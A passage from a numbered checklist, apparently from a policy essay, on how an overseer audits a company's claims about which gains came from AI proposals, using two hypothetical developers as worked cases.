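4. Ask whoever approved a large change what they would have done without the AI's proposal, and look for a dated note of the idea. Neither existed for Developer A's new data order.
5. Check whether each correction is already in the range. The data order wasn't, because the ablations had left it in.
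6. Sample some gains credited to AI as well, since an overseer that checks only human credit can find errors in only one direction.
7. If the range still includes the limit, compare the price of one more test with the cost of a wrong ruling. Developer B's reruns were a bargain when it bore the burden of proof and barely worthwhile when it didn't.
8. Agree on the test's design in advance and collect every result, so that a company like Developer A can't keep trying until one comes out low.
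9. Correct the figure first, and consider a fine only if there is separate evidence of intent. Developer A's three mistakes weren't enough.
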